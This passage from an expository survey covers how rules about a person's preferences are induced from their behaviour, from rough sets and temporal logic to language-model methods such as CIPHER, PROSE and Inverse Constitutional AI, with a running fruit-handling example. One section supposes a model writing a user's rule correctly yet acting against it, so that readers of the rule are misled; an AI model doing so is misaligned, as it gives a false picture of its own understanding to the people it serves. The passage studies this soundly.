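If an ethicist gives opposite verdicts on two cases with identical grades, GenEth prompts the ethicist to add a missing feature, use a finer grade, or change a verdict. Often nobody is available to answer, but the dominance-based rough set approach, which Salvatore Greco, Benedetto Matarazzo and Roman Słowiński began to develop in the 1990s, keeps contradictory decisions in the data and identifies the conclusions they do not affect.

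The approach applies when each attribute has a better and a worse direction. One option dominates another if it is at least as good on every attribute. A consistent person who accepts an option should also accept any option that dominates it. People are nearly, but not perfectly, consistent in this way. In Ben-David and Mandel's experiment, the average student gave the dominating lecturer the lower grade in about 85 of some 4,465 pairs of lecturers, or 1.9%.

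Suppose the neighbour is at the market, where he likes his peaches ripe and cheap. The helper records what he does with five boxes.

| Box | Ripeness | Price | Decision | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | ripe | medium | bought | certainly one to buy |
| B | ripe | high | left | certainly one to leave |
| C | nearly ripe | medium | bought | contradicted by D |
| D | nearly ripe | low | left | contradicted by C |
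| E | hard | low | left | certainly one to leave |

D was as ripe as C and cheaper, but he bought C and left D. To separate such cases from the rest, write D⁺(x) for the boxes that dominate box x and D⁻(x) for the boxes that x dominates, counting x itself in both. If B is the set of boxes he bought, then

certainly to buy = {x : every box in D⁺(x) is in B}

possibly to buy = {x : at least one box in D⁻(x) is in B}

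A is certainly a box to buy because he bought it and no other box dominates it. C is not certainly a box to buy because D dominates it and he left D. C and D are both boxes he might buy, since D dominates C and he bought C. B and E are certainly boxes to leave, by the same definitions with the directions reversed.

The program then looks for short rules that cover each group, using conditions of the form "at least this good" or "at most this good". From the certain cases it gets three rules: he buys ripe peaches that cost no more than a medium price, he leaves high-priced peaches, and he leaves hard peaches. From the larger group it gets a possible rule that he might buy peaches that are at least nearly ripe and cost no more than a medium price. A helper could act on the certain rules and ask him about nearly ripe peaches, while a decision tree would usually have to choose one answer for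 them.

This caution makes the approach sensitive to exceptions. If the man once bought a box of hard, expensive peaches as a favour to a friend, every box he had not bought would dominate it, and no certain rule for leaving peaches would survive. Later versions of the approach allow a limited share of exceptions. The designer must also know which direction is better for each attribute. Someone who likes peaches slightly underripe would appear to contradict himself constantly, although his preference is regular. When there are many attributes, few options dominate each other, so the record contains few contradictions but gives little guidance about new cases.

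### Rules over time

Some preferences are about the order in which things happen. The woman with the apples washes them before they go in the bowl, and a photograph of the finished bowl wouldn't show this. Temporal logic can express it, because it adds operators such as "always" and "at some earlier time" to ordinary logic:

G(in bowl → O washed)

G means "at every moment" and O means "now or at some earlier moment", so the formula requires that whenever an apple is in the bowl, she has already washed it. A recording either satisfies the formula or doesn't.

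Vazquez-Chanlatte, Jha and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Task Specifications from Demonstrations*, worked out how to choose among such formulas. A formula that every recording satisfies may still be uninformative, because almost any behaviour would satisfy it. They therefore compared p, the share of demonstrations that satisfy a formula, with q, the probability that random actions would. With N demonstrations, a formula's score is

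N × [p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))]

as long as p is at least q, and zero otherwise. Suppose that in ten recordings the apples always end up somewhere in the kitchen, which random behaviour would achieve 99% of the time. This formula scores 0.1. If the woman washed the apples first in nine of the ten recordings, and random behaviour would do so half the time, the washing formula scores 3.7. It wins even though she broke it once.

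Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues argued that such formulas are also safer to combine than numerical rewards. In one of their examples, an agent must reach a charging point, avoid lava, and dry off before charging if it gets wet. The agent has to satisfy all three requirements if they are joined with "and", whereas if each earns a reward, it may give up one to gain more of another. The method needs a model of the outcomes of random actions, and it can only select formulas from the pool it searches.

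A person's behaviour can also reveal what they avoid. Scobee and Sastry (2020), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, assumed that the learner already knows the person's goal and looks for constraints that explain why they take a worse route to it. Suppose the neighbour carries fruit to the fridge ten times and always walks around the kitchen rug. A model of someone who only wants to get there quickly gives routes across the rug a combined probability of 60%, so the chance that he would avoid it all ten times is 0.4¹⁰, or about 1 in 9,500. Forbidding the rug raises that chance to 1, which makes the routes he took about 9,500 times as probable. Forbidding a corner that nobody would cross anyway hardly changes the probabilities, so his trips provide almost no evidence about whether it is off limits. The method repeatedly adds the constraint that rules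 out the most probable behaviour without ruling out anything the person did, and stops when a new constraint would make the person's behaviour only slightly more probable.

This involves checking every possible state and action, which is feasible only in small worlds. In *Learning Logic Constraints from Demonstration* (2023), Baert, Leroux and Simoens extended the idea to continuous spaces and wrote the result as a logical rule. They first trained a neural network to recognize places that demonstrators visited. They then trained an unconstrained agent to reach the same goal, and looked for places that it used but the demonstrators did not. They treated these places as likely violations and trained a second network, which they could read as a logical formula, to separate them from the places the demonstrators visited.

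Baert and colleagues tested the method on simulated agents that crossed a square area from the bottom left to the top right while avoiding a forbidden block. The learned rule forbade any point with x < 10.9 and y > 7.6. The overlap between the learned and true blocks (the area they shared divided by the total area they covered) was 0.86. It fell to 0.81 when 10% of the demonstrators ignored the constraint, 0.67 at 20% and 0.40 at 30%. Baert and colleagues considered the method robust up to 20%, which seems generous, since the lower edge of the learned block had dropped from y = 7.6 to y = 4.4 at that level. The rule also gives only coordinates. If the block represents a flower bed, a robot following the rule in another garden will avoid the same corner even if the flowers are somewhere else.

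*From Demonstrations to Task-Space Specifications* (Angelov, Hristov and Ramamoorthy, 2020) bases its rules on objects. Demonstrators guided a robot arm holding a pepper shaker across a table set with bowls, plates, cutlery and glasses. The researchers assigned each demonstrator a type. Careful demonstrators avoided all the objects, normal ones avoided only glasses, and aggressive ones took the shortest path. The demonstrators showed paths that suited their type and paths that didn't, and a neural network learned to tell them apart. With nine paths per scene, it classified 99% of unseen paths correctly.

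Angelov and colleagues used counterfactual analysis to find out which objects mattered. They pasted a picture of an object into a scene and had the network judge random paths again, to see whether its judgments changed. For the careful type, adding any of the objects lowered the share of acceptable paths from 43% to between 27% and 31%. For the normal type, a glass lowered it from 62% to 48%, and the other objects made practically no difference. For the aggressive type, it stayed at 100%. These results recover the three types, but the experiments tested the network rather than the people, and the preferences were instructions that the researchers had written.

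In another task, Angelov and colleagues fixed the form of a rule, then estimated its numbers from simulated paths for moving a drill across a workbench. The rule forbade the robot to come within a minimum distance of an object and penalized it for being within a wider zone. For one participant, the edge of the wider zone around one object could be anywhere from 37 to 159 pixels away. Acceptable paths limit how wide a zone can be, but only unacceptable paths show that it must have some minimum width, so a record of only good behaviour would fit a zone of almost no width.

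### Fixed vocabulary and exact meaning

In nearly all of these systems, the designer chose the vocabulary before the search began. If the vocabulary leaves out a person's real reason, the program may still find a rule that fits. Suppose the neighbour left box D because he still had peaches from box C at home. If the helper's notes give the day of the week but not the contents of his fridge, a decision tree can account for both boxes with a rule about the day. The dominance-based approach would at least mark the boxes as contradictory if it used only ripeness and price, though it couldn't supply the missing reason. GenEth can prompt an ethicist for a new feature, and SYNAPSE, a more recent robot-learning system, takes spoken explanations with its demonstrations, but both then rely on what people can put into words.

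In return, the designer gets a rule that anyone can check exactly. Because the condition was written out, Edwards could see that a soybean rule required too little rain. She also found that for one leaf disease the experts' rule required normal or higher rainfall while the induced rule required normal or lower, so at least one of the rules did not fit the cases.

Still, she could not work out from the published description how to score every part of the rules, and the scoring method can change the result greatly. Michalski and colleagues gave the example of a plant that met six of the seven main conditions for downy mildew. The main part of the rule scores 0.86 if the score is the average over the conditions, which is what they used, and 0 if it is the lowest value among them, which they also tried.

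## Inducing rules in plain language with language models

A language model can write rules in ordinary sentences, so nobody has to list the attributes in advance. If the neighbour left box D because he still had peaches at home, a model that reads a full description of his day might suggest that reason. But rules written this way don't have an exact meaning. Nobody can tell from the words "keep fruit fresh" how a program will apply the rule to a pear, so someone has to give a model the rule and a description of the pear and see what it does.

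Most methods use some version of the same loop. A program shows a language model some examples and asks for rules that would explain them. It merges rules that mean the same thing, then tests each one by having a model apply it to other examples. Depending on the result, it keeps the rule, drops it or asks the model to rewrite it.

The woman who washes her apples has given the helper four examples. She put apples and pears in the bowl, and oranges and melon pieces in the fridge. Suppose a model proposes four rules from these examples, and the helper then sees her put plums in the bowl and whole kiwis in the fridge. The rules might do as follows on all six kinds of fruit.

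| Proposed rule | Right | Wrong | Doesn't apply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apples go in the bowl | 1 | 0 | 5 |
| Fruit goes wherever it stays fresh longest | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Citrus and cut fruit go in the fridge, and the rest in the bowl | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Fruit she eats with the skin on goes in the bowl, and the rest in the fridge | 6 | 0 | 0 |

The apple rule makes no mistakes but is too narrow, because it doesn't cover any other fruit. The freshness rule is too vague, so the model has to interpret it. If the model reasons that most ripe fruit keeps longer in the cold, it will choose the fridge every time and be right half the time. The citrus rule fitted all four original examples and fails only on the kiwis, which leaves the skin rule.

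The skin rule might still be wrong. A program that can rewrite rules could add kiwis to the citrus rule, and then both rules would fit all six examples. The language model would probably still choose the skin rule, because its training text includes a lot about fruit and an edible skin is a sensible reason to wash something. Since this preference doesn't come from the woman's record, it helps the model find her rule if her reasons are ordinary but misleads it if they aren't.

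### Summaries, edits and changes of behaviour

Early systems mostly proposed a rule and used it without testing it. *TidyBot* (Wu, Antonova and colleagues, 2023) described a robot that picks things up off the floor and puts them where a particular person wants them. The user typed in a few example placements, and a program gave them to a version of GPT-3 as lines of code, ending with an unfinished comment for the model to complete. When the examples put yellow shirts and white socks in the drawer and black and dark purple shirts in the closet, the model wrote that light-coloured clothes go in the drawer and dark-coloured clothes in the closet. It then chose where to put new objects using only that sentence.

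Wu and colleagues tested this on 96 written scenarios, with two example objects for each drawer, shelf or box. The model placed 91.2% of new objects correctly using its summary, 78.5% working directly from the examples, and 45.6% with no examples. An earlier version of GPT-3 using summaries placed 84.1% of the example objects correctly, but only 75.7% of new ones. It more often wrote rules like the apple rule, which listed the objects it had seen. The summary also helped the robot's vision system. An image classifier correctly classified 95.5% of objects when choosing among the categories in the summary, compared with 70.7% when choosing among the names of all the objects in the scenario.

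TidyBot used one set of rules for each user, but people often want different things in different contexts. Gao, Taymanov and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits*, addressed this with CIPHER, a program that learns from a user's edits to a writing assistant's drafts. After the user edits a draft, a language model writes a short description of the preference that would explain the edits, and CIPHER stores it with a numerical representation of the source document. When a new document arrives, CIPHER finds the most similar earlier ones (one or five, depending on the version) and turns their descriptions into a single instruction. If the user hardly changed a draft, CIPHER stores the description that guided it, because a model asked to explain the absence of edits would infer that the user had no preference.

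In these experiments, GPT-4 acted as the user and followed preferences that the researchers had written for each type of document, such as bullet points for encyclopedia articles. Across 200 documents, CIPHER reduced the amount of editing by 31% for summaries and 73% for emails, compared with an assistant that learned nothing. Two other programs inferred a single preference for all types of document. On summaries, they caused 20% and 35% more editing than the assistant that learned nothing, so a rule that suits one context can increase editing in another.

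An unexpected change in someone's behaviour can also point to a preference. In an example from *Preference-Conditioned Language-Guided Abstraction* (Peng, Bobu and colleagues, 2024), a person shows a robot how to throw away a can. She takes the direct route when a shirt is on the floor, but makes a detour around a drill. The instruction "throw away the can" doesn't explain the difference, so the program describes both scenes to GPT-4 and asks which preferences would explain it. GPT-4 returns several candidates with probabilities. The program adopts the most probable, such as avoiding electronics, or asks the person if the probabilities are spread over many candidates. It then asks GPT-4 which objects matter given that preference, and hides the rest from the robot's controller. A robot trained this way on the drill also avoided a laptop.

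Comparing two scenes narrows down the possible reasons, but the inferred preferences significantly improved performance in only four of nine simulated scenarios. Each test used just five scenes, so it could have missed real improvements. The program also accepted GPT-4's top explanation without checking it against further demonstrations.

### Testing each rule against the whole record

Constitutional AI is a training method from Anthropic in which a language model judges pieces of text by a written list of principles. Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, reversed it. They started with people's choices between pairs of texts and searched for a constitution, a list of plain-language principles, that would lead a model to the same choices. Formally, they looked for the constitution c that maximizes

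agreement(p₀, p_M(c)), with at most n principles in c

where p₀ stands for the original choices, p_M(c) for the choices that a model M makes when it follows c, and agreement is the share of choices that are the same. A constitution is therefore good or bad relative to a particular model, since another model might read the same sentences differently.

Their algorithm has five steps.

1. A model looks at one pair of texts and the person's choice, and proposes several rules that would explain it, such as "select the more polite output". By default it does this twice for each pair, with differently worded prompts.
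2. The program converts each rule into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning, and sorts the rules into groups with similar numbers.
3. It picks one rule at random from each group and discards the rest.
4. A model applies each remaining rule to every pair, and reports which text the rule favours or that the rule is irrelevant. The program compares these answers with the person's choices.
5. The program drops rules that are wrong more often than right, and rules that apply to fewer than 10% of the pairs. It ranks the others by the number of right answers minus the number of wrong ones, and keeps the top n.

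The 10% threshold would eliminate the apple rule in any household that seldom buys apples. The ranking, which subtracts wrong answers from right ones, also puts accurate but specialized rules at a disadvantage. Findeis and colleagues tested some possible biases on 7,490 choices from PRISM, a collection of people's judgements of chatbot answers. A rule favouring overly long answers applied to 97% of the pairs and was right on about 58% of those. A rule favouring numbered lists applied to 18% and was right on about 72%. The length rule scores about 1,120 and the list rule about 570, even though the length rule is only slightly more accurate than chance.

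It is hard to show that a constitution has captured anything when people chose what the model would have chosen anyway. Findeis and colleagues therefore reversed people's choices in AlpacaEval, another collection of judgements of chatbot answers, so that the text most people rejected counted as the preferred one. They gave the algorithm 65 reversed choices and tested the resulting constitution on 65 others. GPT-4o agreed with 27% of the reversed choices without a constitution and 66% with one. With the original choices, the constitution made little difference.

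The testing in steps 4 and 5 mattered most. When the researchers left it out, accuracy fell on all four datasets, and the constitutions did no better than chance on reversed choices. This suggests that many of the proposed rules were useless or harmful, even though a model had proposed each one to explain a real choice.

No rule changes after step 1, so a good rule has to come from a single pair of texts. *Decoding Human Preferences in Alignment* (Henneking and Beger, 2025) found in trial runs that the proposed rules often fitted one pair too closely. One rule, about a hot sauce, was "Select the response that engages with the user's interest in Sahawiq". Because step 3 picks at random, a rule like this could replace better rules from the same group.

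Henneking and Beger made two changes: they asked the model for more general rules and kept the rule closest to the centre of each group. In a second version, they also grouped the pairs before asking for rules. For each pair, they computed how the chosen text differed from the rejected text in content, style and sentiment. They gave the model three pairs with similar differences and asked for rules that would explain all three.

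They tried both versions on three kinds of data. The first consisted of texts that GPT-4o had rewritten according to known principles. The second contained only pairs of texts with clearly different ratings. The third was an ordinary sample from an Anthropic dataset about harmful requests. As a check, they included a constitution unrelated to the data that, for example, favoured cats over dogs.

| Share of choices reproduced | Known principles | Clear differences | Ordinary sample |
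|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated constitution | 62.5% | 47.0% | 56.6% |
| Original algorithm | 92.0% | 71.2% | 60.7% |
| More general rules, central rule kept | 94.0% | 73.8% | 60.6% |
| Rules proposed from three pairs at once | 93.0% | 76.2% | 60.8% |

Proposing rules from three pairs helped when the differences were clear. On the ordinary sample, neither change had any real effect, and all the constitutions were only about four points better than the one about cats and dogs. This may be partly due to the choices themselves, since Henneking and Beger report that even people struggle to guess which text the annotators preferred. They also found that the model wrote better rules when it was given each text's rating, which raised the accuracy of the first improved version from 73.8% to 76.8% on the pairs with clear differences. A record that shows only which option someone chose doesn't include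 such ratings.

### Comparing the person's work with the model's attempt

A model that describes a writer's preferences from one email may mention things that almost any email has, such as a greeting. In *PREDICT* (Aroca-Ouellette, Mackraz and colleagues, 2024), the model first does the task itself and then explains how the person's version differs. If a helper with no rules would put all the woman's fruit in the fridge, the comparison draws attention to the apples and pears she put in the bowl instead.

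PREDICT then rewrites the rules to account for the differences and tries the task again. It repeats this for up to three rounds, stopping early if its attempt matches the person's. It then splits the rules into parts. "She washes fruit with an edible skin and puts it in the bowl" would become one rule about washing and another about the bowl. If the woman later puts unwashed plums in the bowl, PREDICT can drop the washing rule and keep the other. A model scores each part against several of the person's examples, from −2 if an example strongly contradicts it to +2 if an example strongly confirms it. PREDICT removes any part that averages below 0.25 across at least two examples.

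The researchers first tested PREDICT in a simulated grid of 25 squares containing seven objects. Each of ten simulated users liked one colour and one shape, disliked another colour and another shape, and collected objects accordingly. After up to five examples per user, the overlap between the inferred and true preferences (the number in both lists divided by the number in either) averaged 0.49, compared with 0.41 for a version that inferred preferences in one step and didn't check them. The researchers also scored agents on the objects they collected, adding a point for each liked attribute and subtracting one for each disliked attribute. An agent that followed PREDICT's rules averaged 1.40 points per trip, about two thirds of the 2.06 earned by an agent that knew the true preferences. A program that imitated the users' movements earned almost nothing, even though it had trained on 1,000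 trips by other users.

The same group developed the method further in PROSE, a system that learns from people's writing. *Aligning LLMs by Predicting Preferences from User Writing Samples* (Aroca-Ouellette, Mackraz and colleagues, 2025) tested PROSE with four language models. GPT-4o played users who wrote summaries and emails according to preset preferences, such as the style of an old radio broadcast. A model scored how clearly each new text showed each of the user's preferences, from −2 to +2.

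| What the writing model had to go on | Average score |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the user | −1.00 |
| CIPHER's description | 0.14 |
| PROSE, without comparing the user's text with its own attempt | 0.65 |
| PROSE, comparing once with its first attempt | 0.76 |
| PROSE, comparing repeatedly with its first attempt | 0.98 |
| PROSE, with a new attempt after each revision | 1.07 |
| The user's earlier texts, without any rules | 1.37 |
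| PROSE's rules and the user's earlier texts | 1.49 |
| The user's true preferences | 1.83 |

Each kind of comparison improved the rules a little. Checking the parts against other texts contributed 0.05 to PROSE's score of 1.07. Much of PROSE's lead over CIPHER came from more carefully worded prompts. Using those prompts with CIPHER's steps raised the score from 0.14 to 0.74, about two thirds of the difference between the two systems. PREDICT's lead over CIPHER in writing tasks also came mostly from its prompts. This makes it risky to credit an improvement to a new algorithm unless the older one had equally good prompts.

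On average, the writing models did better with the user's earlier texts than with rules, while TidyBot's model did better with a rule than with examples. The type of preference may explain this. When a user wrote in the form of a tweet, the model tended to write several partial rules about emojis and hashtags and miss the overall form, which it could have copied from an example. Rules worked better for tone, such as being sharply critical. The quality of the model also mattered, as rules did about as well as examples with GPT-4o (1.35 and 1.32).

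Combining rules with examples worked best. Sixteen human judges also preferred texts written with both to texts written from examples alone 69% of the time. The rules were much shorter than the texts they came from, so a model using them read only about a tenth as much. However, PROSE processed and produced about six times as much text to find the rules as its single-step version did.

### The model's default in place of the person's rule

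The freshness rule in the fruit example describes where the model would put fruit if nobody told it anything, though it is worded as a statement about the woman. This is a mild case of a common problem. CIPHER produced something similar for film reviews, where the simulated user wanted summaries in a question-and-answer style. In round 12, CIPHER described the user as liking a "straightforward, clear, and concise writing style", which would fit almost anything GPT-4 writes. By round 123, it had identified the question-and-answer format.

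Testing doesn't reliably remove such rules. The freshness rule failed because the woman kept half her fruit out of the fridge. If she had put everything except the apples in the fridge, the rule would have been right five times out of six and ranked high on the list. Yet it would have added nothing, because a helper without any rules would have made the same choices. The designer can detect this by comparing the rule's accuracy with that of a model given no rule. A better test uses cases in which the person did something the model would not have done, which Findeis and colleagues created by reversing the choices.

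Benchmarks can hide the problem as well. PROSE's developers pointed out that some of the preferences in CIPHER's tests, such as "clear", match what language models do anyway, and that "short", "brief" or "concise" appeared in four of the five sets of preferences for summaries. A program could get some credit by listing "clear and concise" as every user's preferences, so the developers built their own benchmark around preferences that models don't follow unprompted.

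Even then, PROSE proposed generic rules such as being concise and direct. Its final check removed many of them, but this had little effect on the texts because the model wrote that way without them. Such rules would still give someone reading the list a false picture of the user, and they might change how a model with different habits writes.

The model's defaults can also keep it from following correct rules. Findeis and colleagues found that merging duplicate rules lowered accuracy on the reversed AlpacaEval choices. They suggest that repeating a rule helps when it strongly conflicts with the model's defaults.

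### Rules that a model writes but does not apply

A model could write the correct rule and still act against it. It might write that the woman keeps plums in the bowl, then put the next plums in the fridge because they last longer there. Someone who read only the rule would think the helper had understood her.

The evidence is clearer that models sometimes fail to follow rules that other models wrote. GPT-3.5-Turbo, an older and weaker model than GPT-4o, did no better than chance when Findeis and colleagues gave it GPT-4o's constitutions for the reversed choices. Anthropic's Claude models followed one of these constitutions better than GPT-3.5-Turbo did, but not as well as GPT-4o. In Henneking and Beger's study, the model was told to judge only by the constitution. With rules about cats and dogs, it should have matched about half the choices in the dataset built from known principles, but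 it matched 62.5%. They suspect that the model tended to avoid choosing harmful texts whatever the rules were.

Three of the studies gave a model the correct rule and counted the remaining errors, which is one way to separate errors caused by bad rules from errors in applying them. Each study also had a model work directly from the examples.

| Study and measure | Examples only | Model's own rule | Right rule |
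|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues: new objects placed correctly | 78.5% | 91.2% | 97.5% |
| Gao and colleagues: editing per summary, in word fragments | 193 | 165 | 33 |
| Gao and colleagues: editing per email, in word fragments | 162 | 50 | 9 |
| Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues, PROSE: score from −2 to +2 | 1.37 | 1.07 | 1.83 |

In the tidying and writing studies, models applied the right rule well, so most of their errors came from the rules they had written. For example, TidyBot's model misplaced 8% of the objects it had just summarised, but only 3% when a person had written the summary. Gemini 3.1 Pro was worse at applying the right rule on Xu and colleagues' household benchmark, where more than half of its error remained even when the researchers supplied the true preference. Some of the remaining error probably came from trouble understanding the scene and planning the steps, rather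 than from failing to follow the preference.

These tests were also easier than learning from a real person in one respect, because the researchers knew the right rule in every test and could state it in a sentence or two. In the writing studies, a language model had produced the examples by following the rule. The woman's habits with fruit may not fit into any short sentence, in which case nobody could fill in the last column for her.

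Comparing the wording of an induced rule with that of the true rule is less informative than comparing the results of following them. In PROSE's tests, a model rated how similar each description was to the user's true preferences. CIPHER scored 1.46 and PROSE 1.49, while the true preferences themselves scored 3.87. Yet the texts based on PROSE's rules were much better than those based on CIPHER's. Henneking and Beger had a model rate the similarity of constitutions from 1 to 10, and it rated the true constitution's similarity to itself at only 5.8.

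How a model applies a set of rules can also depend on details unrelated to their content. While developing PROSE, the researchers tried sorting the parts of each description by length instead of keeping the order in which the model wrote them. Performance fell by 11%, even though the rules were the same.

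## From a list of rules to a decision

A list of rules doesn't settle a case in which two rules conflict or none applies. Suppose the helper has three rules about the woman who washes her apples. Fruit she eats with the skin on goes in the bowl, soft fruit goes in the fridge, and fruit she has bought for guests goes in the fridge. The first rule is right 80% of the time, and the other two are each right 60% of the time. One evening she brings home soft apricots for a dinner party. Under the first rule, they go in the bowl, but under the other two, they go in the fridge.

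The helper needs an executor, a procedure or model that turns a list of rules into one decision. It could take a majority vote, which puts the apricots in the fridge by two to one. It could follow the most accurate rule that applies, which puts them in the bowl. Or it could count every rule but give accurate ones more weight. The usual weight for a rule that is right a share p of the time is its log-odds:

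weight = ln(p / (1 − p))

The skin rule gets a weight of ln(0.8 / 0.2), or 1.39. The other two rules get 0.41 each, or 0.81 together, so the skin rule wins and the apricots go in the bowl. It would take four of the weaker rules to outweigh it.

These weights are ideal if the bowl and the fridge are equally likely beforehand and the rules' errors are independent. But induced rules often overlap. If the woman buys soft fruit mainly for guests, the two fridge rules are nearly the same rule, and counting both exaggerates the case for the fridge. The 80% could also mislead, because it is an average over all kinds of fruit. The skin rule may reach it by being right about apples and pears, yet usually fail on anything soft. And if she brings home a coconut for herself, none of the three rules applies, so the helper needs a default.

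Some formal systems specify how to turn a list of rules into a decision. ILASP, for example, learns weights and priority levels along with its conditions. The plain-language methods mostly leave this step to a language model.

### How often the rules leave a choice open

*AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (Buyl, Khalaf et al., 2025) measured how often a list of principles settles a choice between two chatbot answers. The researchers used 21 principles from a public consultation, such as "be helpful" and "reject cruelty", and two datasets of people's choices about safety. For each pair of answers, GPT-4o judged which, if either, followed each principle better. The researchers called the result consensus if at least one principle favoured an answer and none favoured the other, conflict if principles favoured different answers, and indifference if no principle favoured either.

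The principles conflicted in 15% to 20% of pairs. Even when there was a consensus, people chose the other answer in 28.9% of cases in one dataset and 14.4% in the other. Buyl and colleagues call these choices arbitrary, which seems too strong. Neither dataset came with a complete list of the principles behind it, so people may have had reasons that were not among the 21. GPT-4o may also have misjudged some pairs.

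When principles conflict, people's choices show which ones they prioritize. The researchers fitted a Bradley–Terry model to these conflicts, giving each principle a weight instead of giving each option a score. In the first dataset, which concerns harmful requests, the principles with the highest weights were rejecting conspiracy theories, avoiding racism and sexism, and rejecting cruelty. Helpfulness, obedience and free speech had low weights. No principle won all its conflicts, so a strict order of priority would have predicted some choices incorrectly.

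In the same dataset, GPT-4o ranked 35% of the pairs of principles in the opposite order from people, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 37%, and DeepSeek-V3 53%. A random ranking would average 50%. Two reward models trained on the dataset differed from people on fewer pairs, 14% and 21%. An ordinary language model used as the executor may therefore apply its own priorities when rules conflict, unless the list includes the person's.

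### One list, several executors

In *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026) divided the work into three roles and tested how much the third, the executor, matters. A discoverer proposes rules from people's choices between two texts. An annotator applies each rule to each pair and reports which text the rule favours, or that it doesn't apply. These reports are the rule's votes. An executor then predicts the person's choice, either by combining the votes or by reading the rules and the texts directly. In the original Inverse Constitutional AI (ICAI) algorithm, the executor is a language model that reads the whole constitution.

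A rule's coverage is the share of pairs it applies to, and its accuracy is the share of those pairs where it favours the text the person chose. Reconstruction accuracy is the share of all choices that an executor predicts correctly, and agreement is the share of pairs where two executors make the same prediction.

The choices came from PRISM, AlpacaEval and Chatbot Arena, a collection of comparisons made by chatbot users. The researchers ran six models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek on each dataset, for a total of 18 set-ups. In each set-up, they built a constitution of 30 rules by repeatedly adding the rule that most improved majority vote on 520 to 800 training choices. They then tested it on 128 to 400 other choices.

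| Executor | Original rules, training choices | Original rules, new choices | ICAI+ rules, new choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 66.4% | 64.5% | 65.5% |
| Majority vote | 69.5% | 60.7% | 64.6% |
| Most accurate rule that applies | 65.2% | 60.1% | 62.5% |
| Many small decision trees | 68.8% | 61.3% | 64.6% |
| One decision tree | 63.2% | 58.0% | 62.3% |

With the original rules, the language model predicted new choices better than any of the explicit procedures did. It agreed with majority vote on only 73.4% of the pairs, so the prediction for more than a quarter of them depended on which method applied the rules.

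Clifford and colleagues point out that a language model can decide which rules matter, make sense of vague wording, and add criteria that aren't on the list. This freedom helped less than one might expect. When two executors disagree about a pair, exactly one is right, and the averages imply that the language model was right about 57% of the time.

ICAI+, the researchers' revised method, changes only how the discoverer finds rules. The discoverer tries each candidate on up to 100 training pairs and drops it early if it hardly ever applies or is right less than about 55% of the time. If a rule is right between about 55% and 65% of the time, a model rewrites it using examples where the rule succeeded and examples where it failed, and the new version goes back into the pool for testing. This continues until there are 50 rules, from which the researchers again selected 30.

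The rewritten rules often contain exceptions. One original rule simply favoured bullet points, while an ICAI+ rule favoured concrete details about features "except when the prompt requests brevity or a simplified format". Such exceptions settle conflicts in advance, so the executor has less to decide. In the kitchen example, the helper could rewrite the skin rule to exclude soft fruit, and then every rule that applies to the apricots would put them in the fridge.

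With ICAI+ rules, majority vote did nearly as well as the language model, and the two agreed on 78.4% of pairs. Some of majority vote's improvement probably came from having more votes to count, since an average of about 15 ICAI+ rules applied to a new pair, compared with about 5 of the 30 original rules. The language model improved by only one point, which is within the margin of error.

Two constitutions can be similarly accurate but explain people's choices differently. On PRISM, a language model reproduced 65.7% of choices with rules found by DeepSeek v3.1 and 66.0% with rules found by GPT-4o-mini. The DeepSeek constitution included rules about understanding the user's concerns and the context of their relationships, while the GPT-4o-mini constitution had rules that favoured inviting the user to elaborate and giving practical advice about cash flow.

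### Different readings of one rule

Counting votes is exact, but someone must first interpret each rule to determine its vote. "Soft fruit" can mean any fruit that gives when pressed or, in Britain, berries and currants. On the second reading, the rule doesn't apply to apricots, and the vote on where to put them is tied at one each.

To measure such differences, Clifford and colleagues had all six models apply the same 60 original rules. When two models both judged that a rule applied to a pair, they agreed on which text it favoured 72.2% of the time. A single model agreed with its own earlier answers 80.5% of the time. With the rewritten ICAI+ rules, models agreed with each other 73.0% of the time, so the rewriting did little to make them apply rules the same way.

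The researchers attribute much of the gap to real differences in interpretation, but weak models also seem to account for a lot of it. DeepSeek v3.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o agreed with each other on 78% to 80% of votes on the original rules, nearly as often as a model agreed with itself. GPT-5.4-nano, the weakest of the six, agreed with the others on only 65% to 67%. The estimates for individual pairs of models are imprecise, but they suggest that a capable annotator would remove some of the disagreement, though not the fifth of cases in which a model contradicts itself.

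Models also disagree about principles that people wrote with care. In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), He, Nadeem and colleagues had five models judge whether chatbot answers complied with 56 rules adapted from Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models. For 20 of the rules, at least one model dissented in more than half of the conversations. For a rule about desiring only humanity's benefit, this happened in over 85%. This measure counts a single dissenter as disagreement, but *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) found only moderate agreement on a stricter one. Three models judged answers against OpenAI's published rules for its chatbots, with agreement of 0.42 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Most of the disagreements came from different readings of the rules rather than oversights.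 In one case, the models disagreed about whether a home-school science curriculum was factual and reliable when it contained no falsehoods but left out evolution and climate change.

To reduce disagreement between models, He and colleagues borrowed from the conventions judges follow when reading statutes. They tested 12 instructions, such as to read a rule narrowly or by its purpose, on the five most disputed rules. Most made the models agree more, though only a few helped with the rule about humanity's benefit. But even if all the models read "soft fruit" the same way, their reading could still differ from what the woman means.

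### Weighing as the tacit part

The person may be unable to describe how they weigh the rules, just as Morris and colleagues' participants had trouble reporting how they combined the attributes of a home. The woman might agree with all three rules about fruit and still be unable to say why the apricots went in the fridge. If a language model is given the three rules and also chooses the fridge, perhaps because apricots can spoil, the model has supplied the part she couldn't state, and its basis for the choice may differ from hers. The list will still appear to have captured her preference.

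One way to detect this is to have a model score an answer on each criterion and then give an overall verdict. If the verdict depends only on the criteria, some formula should predict the verdict from the scores. *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation* (2026) cites results from formulas that allowed for curved relationships and for interactions between criteria. These formulas explained 74% of the variation in GPT-4o-mini's verdicts but only 10% of the variation in DeepSeek-R1-32B's. A more complicated formula might explain more, but someone who read only DeepSeek's criteria would learn little about how it reached its verdicts.

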